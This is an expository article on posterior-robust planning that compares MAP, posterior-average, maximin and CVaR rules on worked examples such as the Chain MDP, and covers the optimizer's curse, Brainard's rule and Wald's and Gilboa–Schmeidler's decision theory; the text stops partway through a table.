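# Posterior-robust planning: choosing a plan that holds up across plausible models

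## The problem: many plausible models, one plan

Posterior-robust planning means choosing a plan when limited data leave several models of the world plausible, so that the plan still performs acceptably if the leading model is wrong. It draws on decision theory, operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. The planner, a person or a program, must commit to a plan before knowing which model is true. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) note that a plan can do much worse than expected when the probabilities behind it are wrong, and they cite healthcare and vehicle routing as fields where such errors carry high stakes.

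### Models, policies and values

A model, written θ, is one complete hypothesis about what the planner does not know. A plan is a course of action. A policy, written π, is a plan that also specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. The value J(π, θ) is the expected total reward of π if θ is true.

Most of the literature writes its models as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each step. Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives

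J(π, θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation E runs over all the paths that π can take through θ. The model stays the same from the first step to the last.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses a small MDP called the Chain problem as an example. It has five states in a row, and in each state the planner chooses between two actions. Action 1 moves the planner one state to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2. Action 2 does the same with the probabilities swapped. Every return to the start gives a reward of 2. Moving right gives no reward, but in the last state, the outcome that would otherwise move the planner right gives a reward of 10.

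If the planner in this MDP always picks the same action, and that action succeeds with probability p, then a fraction 1 − p of steps give a reward of 2. A step gives a reward of 10 only when it and the four steps before it all succeed. The long-run average reward per step, without discounting, is therefore 2(1 − p) + 10p⁵. This average is about 3.68 for always choosing action 1 and about 1.60 for always choosing action 2.

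These figures depend on the model. If action 1 succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would earn about 1.58 per step, slightly less than action 2. The two policies earn the same amount when the success probability is about 0.61. To determine which policy is better, a planner must determine whether the true probability is above or below that value.

### From data to a posterior

Bayesian inference turns observations into a probability for each model. The planner starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over models that expresses what it believed before it saw any data. It then works out how probable the observed data D would be under each model, and multiplies:

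p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the planner rescales the products to sum to one. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior.

For an action that either succeeds or fails, the planner updates its belief by counting successes and failures. The usual prior over the unknown success probability p is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the planner starts from Beta(1, 1), tries action 1 ten times, and sees seven successes and three failures. The likelihood is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, and multiplying it by the prior gives Beta(8, 4). In general, k successes and m failures turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + m).

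The mean of Beta(8, 4) is 8/12, or about 0.67, which is above the 0.61 threshold, where action 1 is better. But the distribution is wide. After ten trials, the planner should still assign a probability of roughly 0.3 to the success rate being below 0.61, which would make its favoured policy the worse of the two. Seventy successes in a hundred trials would reduce that probability to about 0.03.

When an action can lead to more than two states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one number for each possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the number for the state reached. A planner without prior knowledge commonly starts every number at 1, as *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes.

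The prior matters most when data are few. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, writes the posterior mean as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior mean, with weights n/(n + a₀) and a₀/(n + a₀), where n is the number of trials and a₀ is the sum of the prior's parameters. In the example, a₀ is 2, so the ten trials get 10/12 of the weight. If the planner had started with Beta(10, 10), a firmer belief that success and failure are about equally likely, the same trials would get only a third of the weight, and the posterior mean would be 0.57, on the other side of the threshold. Two planners with the same data can therefore favour different policies because of their priors alone, before any decision about how cautious to be.

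Counting fails when the states are continuous, because the same transition hardly ever occurs twice. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead trains N neural networks as candidate models and gives them equal probabilities at first. Each new observation multiplies a candidate's probability by the likelihood that candidate assigned to it. The posterior is then a short list of numbers, as in the table of plans below.

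The goal may also be unknown. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and infers the reward function behind the expert's choices. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, can make the same behaviour optimal. Bayesian methods keep a distribution over reward functions, an approach that *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The usual Bayes' rule updates this distribution. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data are pairs of situations and expert actions, and the likelihood is an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert tends to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one.

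*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the rewards for entering mud, water and lava are unknown. The program starts with a prior over all three rewards and updates it after each demonstration. If the expert takes a long detour around lava, reward functions that penalize lava become more probable.

### Epistemic uncertainty and chance

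The planner in the Chain problem faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within a model. Even if the planner knew that action 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, it could not predict whether the next attempt would succeed. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is true, in this case about the success probability.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate chance from epistemic uncertainty with two experiments. In the first, the planner runs one policy several times in a single MDP, and the returns differ only by chance. In the second, the planner draws several MDPs from the posterior, runs the same policy many times in each, and records the average return for each MDP. The spread of those averages, which is the spread of J(π, θ) across models, is the epistemic uncertainty that posterior-robust planning tries to manage. A single MDP with fixed probabilities cannot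 represent it. Badings (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, likewise says that MDPs in general capture chance adequately but do not account robustly for epistemic uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduce, while chance is left untouched. The definition fits the coin-like action above, but some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data come from the usual source, and disappears only when data come from somewhere else. In the Chain problem, for example, suppose that the success probability of action 1 differs from state to state, and that all the records come from a policy that never reached the last state. More records from that policy would not reduce the planner's uncertainty about the last state. A planner therefore cannot assume that a large dataset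 has made its posterior narrow where its plan needs it to be.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends that machine learning drop both terms because researchers have given them too many meanings. It proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its losses. The distinction is still clear enough to use when a planner has an explicit list of models, because aleatoric uncertainty is then the randomness that J(π, θ) averages over and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about θ.

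### Three plans and three models

The table below gives a minimal example, with three models that remain plausible given the data and three plans to choose from. Each entry in the lower rows is a value J(π, θ), which already averages over chance within the model.

| | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | −30 |
| Plan B | 8 | 6 | −5 |
| Plan C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

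This posterior could come from equal priors and a record that is twice as probable under θ1 as under θ2, and six times as probable under θ1 as under θ3.

Plan A is best under θ1, B under θ2 and C under θ3, so no plan is best regardless of how probable each model is. The choice matters most under θ3, the least probable model, where 31 points separate the best plan from the worst, compared with 8 under θ1.

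The data supply only the row of probabilities, so they cannot settle which plan to choose. Two planners may accept every number in the table and still disagree, because one refuses any plan that could lose 30 while the other accepts a 0.1 probability of that loss for a likely gain of 10. Neither has misread the evidence. More data might move nearly all the probability into one column and end the disagreement, but the planner has to act now.

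The planner still needs a rule for weighing the columns, and researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) argues for the posterior average, because plans built for the worst case are often too conservative and averaging agrees with Bayesian decision theory. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) argues that the choice depends on the planner's attitude to risk. In his analysis of one-off decisions about a hidden state, a planner that cares only about the average result needs the full posterior, while one that wants a result that holds with high probability can use a well-chosen set of possibilities and guard against the worst of them.

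### Four families of rules

Each rule below reduces a plan's row to one number and picks the plan with the largest number. The rules differ in how they use the posterior.

- Planning for the most probable model: maximise J(π, θ̂), where θ̂ is the model with the highest posterior probability p(θ | D).
- Planning for the posterior average: maximise Σ p(θ | D) J(π, θ), with the sum over all models.
- Planning for the worst model in a set: maximise min J(π, θ), with the minimum over the models θ in a chosen set Θ of plausible models.
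- Planning for the average over a bad tail: maximise CVaR_α(π) = max over ξ of { ξ − (1/α) Σ p(θ | D) max(ξ − J(π, θ), 0) }.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average value over the worst share α of the posterior. In the formula, ξ is a trial cut-off between bad and acceptable values. The sum measures how far the bad values fall below ξ, and maximizing over ξ places the cut-off at the edge of the worst share. When α = 1, CVaR is the average over the whole posterior. As α approaches 0, only the worst model with nonzero probability counts. Simeone also uses α for the bad share, but Benyamine and colleagues use it for the remaining share, so their α = 0 gives the plain average.

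Planning for the worst of several plausible models is different from guarding against bad luck within one known model. Suppose the planner knows the model exactly, and in that model plan A ends with 10, 2 or −30 by chance, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same numbers as in the table. Over many runs, plan A loses 30 about one time in ten, and gains from the other runs offset the loss. In the table, if θ3 is true, plan A loses 30 on average every time the planner uses it, so repeating it adds to the loss. A few well-chosen trials might reveal in time that θ3 is true, but when the model is already known, further study can't predict the next chance outcome.

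Benyamine and colleagues express the difference through the order of two operations. A planner who fears bad luck applies a cautious measure, such as the minimum or CVaR, to the total rewards of individual runs in one known model. A planner who fears a wrong model first averages the total rewards over the runs within each model, which gives J(π, θ), and then applies the cautious measure to these averages across models.

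Averaging the outcomes under each model before comparing models hides how much those outcomes vary from run to run. If plan A under θ1 returned 20 in half its runs and 0 in the rest, its entry would still be 10. The maximin rule, which maximises the lowest value in the set, would treat that entry the same as one from a plan that returns 10 on every run. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) identifies this as a limitation of the robust approach, which ignores the risk of a poor outcome on any given run.

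## Planning on a single estimate or on the average

Certainty-equivalent planning, also called plug-in planning, treats one estimate of the model as exact. The simplest version uses the most probable model, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the table of three plans and three models, MAP planning and planning for the posterior average give different plans.

### The most probable model

MAP planning first picks θ1, which has probability 0.6, and then looks for the best plan under θ1. That is plan A, worth 10. The average values are:

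- Plan A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−30) = 3.6
- Plan B: 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 6.1
- Plan C: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

Plan B has the higher average score, so the MAP planner, which chooses A, scores 2.5 points lower on average. Plan A beats B by 2 under θ1 and loses to it by 4 under θ2. Weighted by the models' probabilities, these differences cancel (+1.2 and −1.2). The whole gap of 2.5 therefore comes from θ3, which has a probability of only 0.1.

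MAP planning uses only the θ1 column of the table, so it would still pick plan A if A's value under θ3 were −3,000, or if the three probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Enough evidence for θ1 would make A a good choice. If θ2 stays three times as probable as θ3, A has the highest average once the probability of θ1 exceeds about 0.82.

Statisticians justify a single estimate by a loss function, which measures how bad each error is. According to *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021), the posterior mean corresponds to squared loss, the median to absolute loss and the mode to zero-one loss. Zero-one loss treats every wrong answer as equally bad, so the mode suits someone who wants to name the true model as often as possible. For a planner, some errors are worse than others. Plan A falls short of the best plan for the true model by 4 if that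 model is θ2 and by 31 if it is θ3.

### How rescaling moves the most probable point

MAP planning has a further problem when the unknown is continuous. A continuous posterior assigns each point a density, which is probability per unit of the parameter, so rescaling the parameter changes the density. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives the density on the new scale as the density on the old scale times a factor for the local stretching. If the planner stretches the scale more in some places than in others, that factor varies, and the peak of the density, which is the MAP estimate, can move.

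In the Chain problem, seven successes in ten trials gave a Beta(8, 4) posterior for the success probability p of action 1. Its density is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³ and peaks at p = 0.70. If the planner records the same belief as odds, o = p/(1 − p), the change of variables multiplies the density by (1 − p)². The density of o is therefore proportional to p⁷(1 − p)⁵ and peaks where p = 7/12, or about 0.58.

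Action 1 is better above a threshold of about 0.61, which lies between the two peaks. A MAP planner who works with probabilities will always choose action 1, and one who works with odds will always choose action 2, even though both have the same data and beliefs.

*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives an extreme case in which θ is replaced by (θ − θ₀)³, where θ₀ is any chosen point. This compresses the scale around θ₀ so much that the density there becomes infinite, so the MAP estimate is θ₀ regardless of the data.

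*Measuring Statistical Evidence* treats this as a subtle issue that disappears once the statistician divides the parameter space into meaningful cells. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) instead uses Riemannian geometry to define a density whose peak stays in place when the coordinates change. Either method gives the planner a stable estimate, but the plan still doesn't account for what happens if that estimate is wrong.

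The posterior mean also depends on the scale used for the parameter. For Beta(8, 4), the mean of p is 0.67, while the mean of the odds is 8/3, which corresponds to p = 0.73. A plan's average value over the posterior doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the scale doesn't change the plan's value under each model or that model's share of the posterior.

### Average value and the average model

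Averaging the value of each plan is different from planning with the average model. The first method maximises E[J(π, θ)]. The second computes the mean E[θ] and maximises J(π, E[θ]), which is another form of plug-in planning.

The two methods agree when value is linear in the unknown. Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, and the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the step enters mud. If w is the vector of unknown weights and μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, then

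J(π, w) = w · μ(π), so E[J(π, w)] = E[w] · μ(π).

For example, suppose every step costs 1 and a short route has four steps, two of them through mud. A dry detour has eight steps. Each muddy step costs an extra 1 with probability 0.75 or an extra 9 with probability 0.25, which is 3 on average. The short route is worth −6 in the first case and −22 in the second, for an average of −10. Planning with the average extra cost of 3 also gives −10, so averaging the values and averaging the costs both lead to the detour, which is worth −8. MAP planning uses only the more likely extra cost of 1, so it takes the short route.

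Uncertain transition probabilities usually break the linearity because a plan's value depends on products of them. In the Chain problem, always choosing action 1 earns 2(1 − p) + 10p⁵ per step in the long run. Suppose the planner has seen four successes in seven trials, which gives a Beta(5, 4) posterior with a mean of 0.56, and knows that action 2 earns 1.60. In the average model, action 1 earns about 1.42, so the planner chooses action 2. But p⁵ averages 0.098 over the posterior and is only 0.053 at the mean. The average value of action 1 is therefore about 1.87, so a planner that averages values chooses action 1.

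The average model understates the chance of a long run of successes because it treats five attempts as independent draws, each with a 0.56 probability of success. The attempts share one unknown success rate, and if that rate is high, all five are likely to succeed. Averaging results over the possible rates favours the bolder policy here, because high rates raise the average more than low rates lower it.

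All of these averages are for a policy fixed in advance; one that learns while acting can use early results to change course.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner often compares many options using noisy estimates of their value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the planner should expect the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated analyses).

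To see why, write Vᵢ for the estimate of option i and μᵢ for its true value. The planner chooses the option c with the highest estimate. If b is the option that is truly best, then

E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c].

The first step holds because c has the highest estimate, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no option is worth more than b. The difference between E[V_c] and E[μ_c] is the expected disappointment.

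Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in the online explainer *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who picks the option with the highest estimate expects, on average, 0.85 from an option whose true value is zero. With thirty such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.04.

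The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best of the three options 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

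Plug-in planning is open to the same error. Even the five-state Chain problem has 32 policies that assign one action to each state. A planner who computes every policy's value in a single fitted model and picks the highest tends to pick one whose value that model overstates. The errors in the 32 values all come from the same fitted model, so the figures for independent estimates don't apply directly.

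The curse also affects tested policies. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, find that the usual estimate of the effect of the policy that performed best in a randomised trial is biased, and that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. In safety testing, the selection can hide risk. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a program that uses records from a safe policy to estimate the risk of bolder ones. If the program then picks the boldest policy that still looks safe, it favours policies whose risk it has underestimated.

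Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing the options. Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has noise with standard deviation s. The posterior mean is then

V × τ² / (τ² + s²).

With τ = 5, an estimate of 10 with noise of 10 shrinks to 2, while an estimate of 7 with noise of 2 shrinks only to about 6, so the ranking reverses. If every estimate were equally noisy, the ranking would stay the same, but the planner would expect less from the top-ranked option.

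A planner also has to estimate τ, the spread of true values. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis treats τ as another unknown and infers it from all the estimates together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did an article by the post's author a year later.

Planning for the posterior average already includes the adjustment. Given the data, a plan's posterior average is its expected value, and selecting the plan with the highest average doesn't change that. This protection against the curse depends on a sound prior and an accurate calculation. If the planner approximates the posterior with a few randomly drawn models, the averages become noisy estimates, and choosing the highest reintroduces the curse.

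### When averaging produces caution

Averaging can make a planner act less strongly without any preference for safety. Suppose the planner wants an outcome of 1 and chooses an action a that produces θa. The effect θ has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss is the squared distance from the target, and its expectation is

E[(1 − θa)²] = (1 − a)² + 0.25a².

The plug-in planner sets θ to 1 and chooses a = 1. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.25, for a total of 0.25. Choosing a = 0.8 gives the minimum, 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The smaller action misses the target on average, but it scales down the error that comes from not knowing θ.

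For a target y and an effect with mean μ and variance σ², the best action is

a = yμ / (μ² + σ²).

This is called Brainard's rule, after William Brainard, the economist who popularised it. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) also found that a policymaker should generally use every available instrument, even for a single target. If the planner has two actions with independent effects like the one above, setting each to 4/9 reduces the expected loss to 0.11, because their errors partly offset each other.

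This kind of caution arises only if the planner is uncertain about the effect of the action. If the planner knows that θ is 1 but an unpredictable shock u with mean zero adds to the outcome, the expected loss is (1 − a)² + Var(u). The shock raises the expected loss by the same amount for every action, so a = 1 remains best. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, explains that economic models long relied on this case. With a known linear economy, a quadratic objective and additive shocks, uncertainty about future shocks does not affect the interest rate a central bank should choose.

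Averaging can also make the best plan less cautious. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the same bank, extends Brainard's problem to several periods and a small model of the Australian economy. With uncertain model parameters, the best response to most types of shock was stronger, mainly because the bank did not know how long shocks persist. If a deviation x becomes ρx in the next period, its expected squared size is (E[ρ]² + Var(ρ))x². Uncertainty about ρ therefore raises the expected loss from leaving part of the deviation in place, so the planner should correct more of it now.

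### Plug-in, cautious and do-nothing rules

*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) tests how well Brainard's rule performs when the policymaker has only a noisy estimate X of the effect θ. The paper assumes outcomes are linear in the actions and the loss is quadratic. Most of its results also assume normal noise with a known covariance. It measures risk, the expected loss over repeated datasets with the true θ held fixed. A posterior average instead fixes the data and averages over θ.

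With one action, one target of 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, they compare three rules:

- Plug-in: a = 1/X.
- Cautious: a = X/(X² + σ²), the best action on average for a planner who started with a flat prior over θ.
- Do nothing: a = 0, whatever the data.

If X = 1 and σ = 0.5, the cautious action is 0.8, as before. The plug-in and cautious actions differ more when X is close to zero. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and the planner observes 0.1. The plug-in action is 10, which produces an outcome of 5 and a loss of 16. The cautious action is about 0.38, with a loss of 0.65, compared with a loss of 1 for doing nothing.

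Such accidents happen often enough that the plug-in rule has infinite risk for every nonzero θ, however small the noise. When the true effect equals the standard deviation of the noise, the plug-in action has a 31% chance of being worse than doing nothing. In this one-target problem, the cautious rule never has a higher risk than doing nothing.

With several targets, the cautious rule loses that advantage. If one instrument moves two equally weighted targets in opposite directions by the same amount, any improvement in one worsens the other by at least as much, so the best choice is to do nothing. A policymaker who reacts to noisy estimates will sometimes act anyway. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with two or more targets, doing nothing is the only rule with the lowest possible worst-case risk, provided that the policymaker can't rule out effects near zero.

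They still recommend the cautious rule, because its worst case is only slightly worse and it can do far better when the data are informative. For a single instrument and normal noise, they calculate that its risk is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing. This figure assumes that a numerical search from a million starting points found the true maximum. Their proof gives a looser limit of 16.9%, which rises to 86.6% for two instruments. The plug-in rule can have finite risk when there are at least two more targets than instruments, but some patterns of noise still make its worst-case risk arbitrarily large.

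In an application to US monetary policy, the task was to choose one interest-rate action to bring unemployment and inflation towards their targets over twenty quarters, making 40 targets in all. Across 90 sets of forecasts made between 1980 and 2022, the cautious actions were noticeably smaller than the plug-in ones but well away from zero on most dates. In simulations based on this application, the cautious rule did almost as well as the plug-in rule when the data were informative and had much smaller losses in the worst outcomes.

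These results depend on an unbiased estimate of the effect. If the policymaker must allow for any bias at all, doing nothing again becomes the only rule with the lowest worst-case risk, even with one instrument and one target. Brainard's formula corrects for the size of the noise but not for an estimate that is wrong on average.

### Where plug-in planning does well

Caution gains very little when the estimate is accurate. In Brainard's problem with a mean effect of 1, the plug-in action has an expected loss of σ² and the cautious action has an expected loss of σ²/(1 + σ²). Caution therefore reduces the loss by 20% at σ = 0.5 but by only about 1% at σ = 0.1.

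The strongest case for plug-in planning comes from linear-quadratic control, which applies to problems such as holding a machine near a set point. The next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and input. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study the case where an engineer fits the dynamics to data, computes the best controller for the fitted system and runs it on the real one indefinitely.

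Mania and colleagues prove that if the error in the fitted dynamics is at most ε, the plug-in controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times ε². Dean and colleagues had earlier proved an excess-cost bound proportional to ε for a robust controller, which is designed to tolerate modelling errors. Estimation error usually falls as 1/√N with N samples, so the excess-cost bound falls as 1/N for the plug-in controller and as 1/√N for the robust one.

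The square arises because the cost is flat around its minimum. A small error in the estimated dynamics produces a similarly small error in the controller, which raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

The result assumes that the engineer knows the cost function and that its matrices are positive definite, so every deviation and every use of control is penalized. The main explicit bound also requires a controllable system, one that some sequence of inputs can move from any state to any other, although a different calculation relaxes this. Most importantly, ε must be small, much smaller than the robust controller requires. The plug-in bound also has larger constants, so it is better only when ε is small enough for ε² to offset them. Mania and colleagues compare upper bounds, but they note that Dean and colleagues had seen the same pattern in experiments, where plug-in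 control did better than robust control when estimates were accurate but needed more accurate estimates to keep the system stable.

A system with one state variable shows what happens when the error is too large. Suppose the fitted model predicts that deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step without control, and the cost function penalizes control very heavily. The best controller for that model then subtracts about 0.37 times the deviation at each step, which reduces the growth factor to 0.83, so deviations die out. If the true factor is 1.3, the same controller reduces it to 0.93 and the system remains stable. If the true factor is 1.4, the controller reduces it only to 1.03, so deviations grow by about 3% per step and the long-run cost is infinite.

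## Planning against the worst model in a set

Under the maximin rule, the planner chooses the plan whose lowest value over a set Θ of plausible models is highest. The choice depends heavily on which models the planner includes in Θ. If Θ contains all three models in the table, the lowest values are −30 for plan A, −5 for B and 1 for C, so the planner chooses C. Without θ3, the lowest values are 2, 6 and 2, so the planner chooses B.

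### Wald's minimax rule

Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats a statistical problem as a choice among procedures that turn data into decisions. In one example, an inspector tests a sample from a lot of manufactured units and then accepts or rejects the whole lot without knowing the share of defective units. Under each possible truth, a procedure has a risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of testing. A minimax procedure makes the highest of these risks as low as possible. A loss is a negative value, so minimising the highest loss is the same as maximising the lowest value.

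Wald's statistician chooses a procedure before seeing the data and guards against every state of the world the problem allows. A planner with a posterior has already seen the data and can use them to exclude implausible models from the set it guards against.

Wald considered minimax reasonable when the experimenter doesn't know the prior or none exists. When the experimenter knows the prior, Wald regarded the Bayes solution, the procedure with the lowest average risk, as optimal. He also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax procedure is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, the one that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

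In the table, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on θ3. The best plan under this prior is C, which earns 1, and C would average more than 1 under any other prior. A maximin planner therefore chooses C, as would an averaging planner who is certain that θ3 is true.

### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a different reason to take worst-case rules seriously. Leonard Savage had shown that anyone who obeys his axioms acts as if maximising average utility under a single set of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described choices in which many reasonable people neither follow those axioms nor wish to.

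In one of Ellsberg's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the first urn. No probability of drawing black from the second urn fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think black has a probability below one half in the second. Preferring the first urn for red implies the same about red, but the two probabilities must sum to one.

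Preferring the first urn is consistent with judging each bet by its worst case over several probabilities. Suppose a person thinks that the share of black balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A bet on either colour is then worth $40 in the worst case, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50. The person has to average over the draws from each possible composition of the urn, then take the minimum over compositions. If they took the minimum over single draws instead, every bet would be worth $0, and they would have no reason to prefer either urn.

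Ellsberg presented his bets to other decision theorists. Some followed the axioms, while others, including Savage himself, violated them and stood by their choices after reflection. A minority preferred to bet on the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought this preference no less reasonable. So some careful people depart from expected utility, but this doesn't establish that a worst-case rule should replace it.

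### The axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which axioms lead to the worst-case rule. Their paper appeared in a journal in 1989. They study preferences between acts, where an act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. To mix two acts, a person tosses a coin, possibly a weighted one, to decide which act's lottery to receive. The axioms are:

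- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
- Certainty independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
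- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the first five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over the states such that the person ranks each act f by

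min over P ∈ C of E_P[u(f)].

The sixth axiom makes C unique.

Certainty independence applies only to mixtures with constant acts, so it is weaker than the independence axiom of expected utility, which applies to mixtures with any act. Let f be a bet on black from the unknown urn, worth $40 in the worst case, and let g be a bet on black from the known urn, worth $50. Suppose each is mixed half and half with a bet on red from the unknown urn. The mixture with f wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. The mixture with g is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = $45 in the worst case. Mixing has reversed the preference between f and g, which full independence forbids.

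The reversal occurs because a composition of the unknown urn that is bad for the bet on black is good for the bet on red, and vice versa, so the two bets hedge each other. A constant act pays the same in every state, so it can't hedge anything, and certainty independence still holds.

C is a set of distributions over states, and the planner's Θ is a set of models. If the states are the models in Θ and C contains every distribution over them, the two minima are equal, because an average over several models can't be lower than the value under the worst of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that when C represents the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply Wald's criterion.

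The axioms place no limit on the size of C. C could contain a single distribution, which gives ordinary expected utility, or every distribution over the states, so a planner who accepts all six axioms still has to decide which models to guard against.

### The Bayesian objection

To a Bayesian, the maximin rule wastes information, because a model's probability has no effect on the choice once the model is in the set. If the set contains all three models, the planner chooses C whether θ3 has a probability of 0.1 or one in a million. Even at 0.1, C averages only 1.9, compared with 6.1 for B.

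The planner also ignores all of a plan's values except the lowest. If the set is {θ1, θ2}, plans A and C tie with a lowest value of 2, although A is better by 8 under θ1 and equally good under θ2. Wald's defence of minimax doesn't obviously apply here, since he proposed it for experimenters without a known prior, and this planner has a full posterior.

The usual reply is that the planner may not trust the posterior's probabilities, because they depend partly on the prior. In the Chain problem, two planners with the same ten trials favoured different policies because they started from different priors. If neither prior is easier to defend, averaging over one of the posteriors makes the plan depend on an arbitrary choice of prior. A maximin planner only has to decide which models are plausible enough to consider.

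This reply is weaker when the planner builds the set from the same posterior. A different prior could then add θ3 to the set or remove it, and the plan would change abruptly. When data are plentiful, reasonable priors usually lead to similar posteriors, so ignoring the probabilities is harder to justify. The case for maximin is strongest when data are scarce, the prior is disputed and the planner cannot accept a very bad result.

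### Building the set from a posterior

The most cautious set to plan against is the whole support of the posterior, meaning every model that the data have not ruled out. With a continuous posterior, this can make the data irrelevant. In the Chain problem, always choosing action 1 earns least, about 1.28 per step, when its success probability p is about 0.45. Suppose the planner knows that action 2 earns 1.60. A Beta posterior never rules out any value of p between 0 and 1, so the worst case for action 1 stays at about 1.28, and the planner will choose action 2 even after a million successes with action 1.

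A credible region, which holds a stated share of the posterior probability, shrinks as data accumulate. After seven successes in ten trials, the central 95% region for p runs from about 0.39 to 0.89. It contains 0.45, so the planner still chooses action 2. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the region runs from about 0.67 to 0.73. Action 1 earns at least about 2.0 everywhere in this region, so the planner switches to it. Regions for a whole set of transition probabilities are harder to construct but serve the same purpose.

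If the posterior is a list of models, the planner can add models in order of probability. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start with the most probable model and continue until the total probability exceeds a chosen number β between 0 and 1. They use this set in an agent that can also hand control to a trusted mentor. Applied to the table, their rule gives:

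| β | Models in the set | Plan chosen | Lowest value in the set | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | θ1 | A | 10 | 3.6 |
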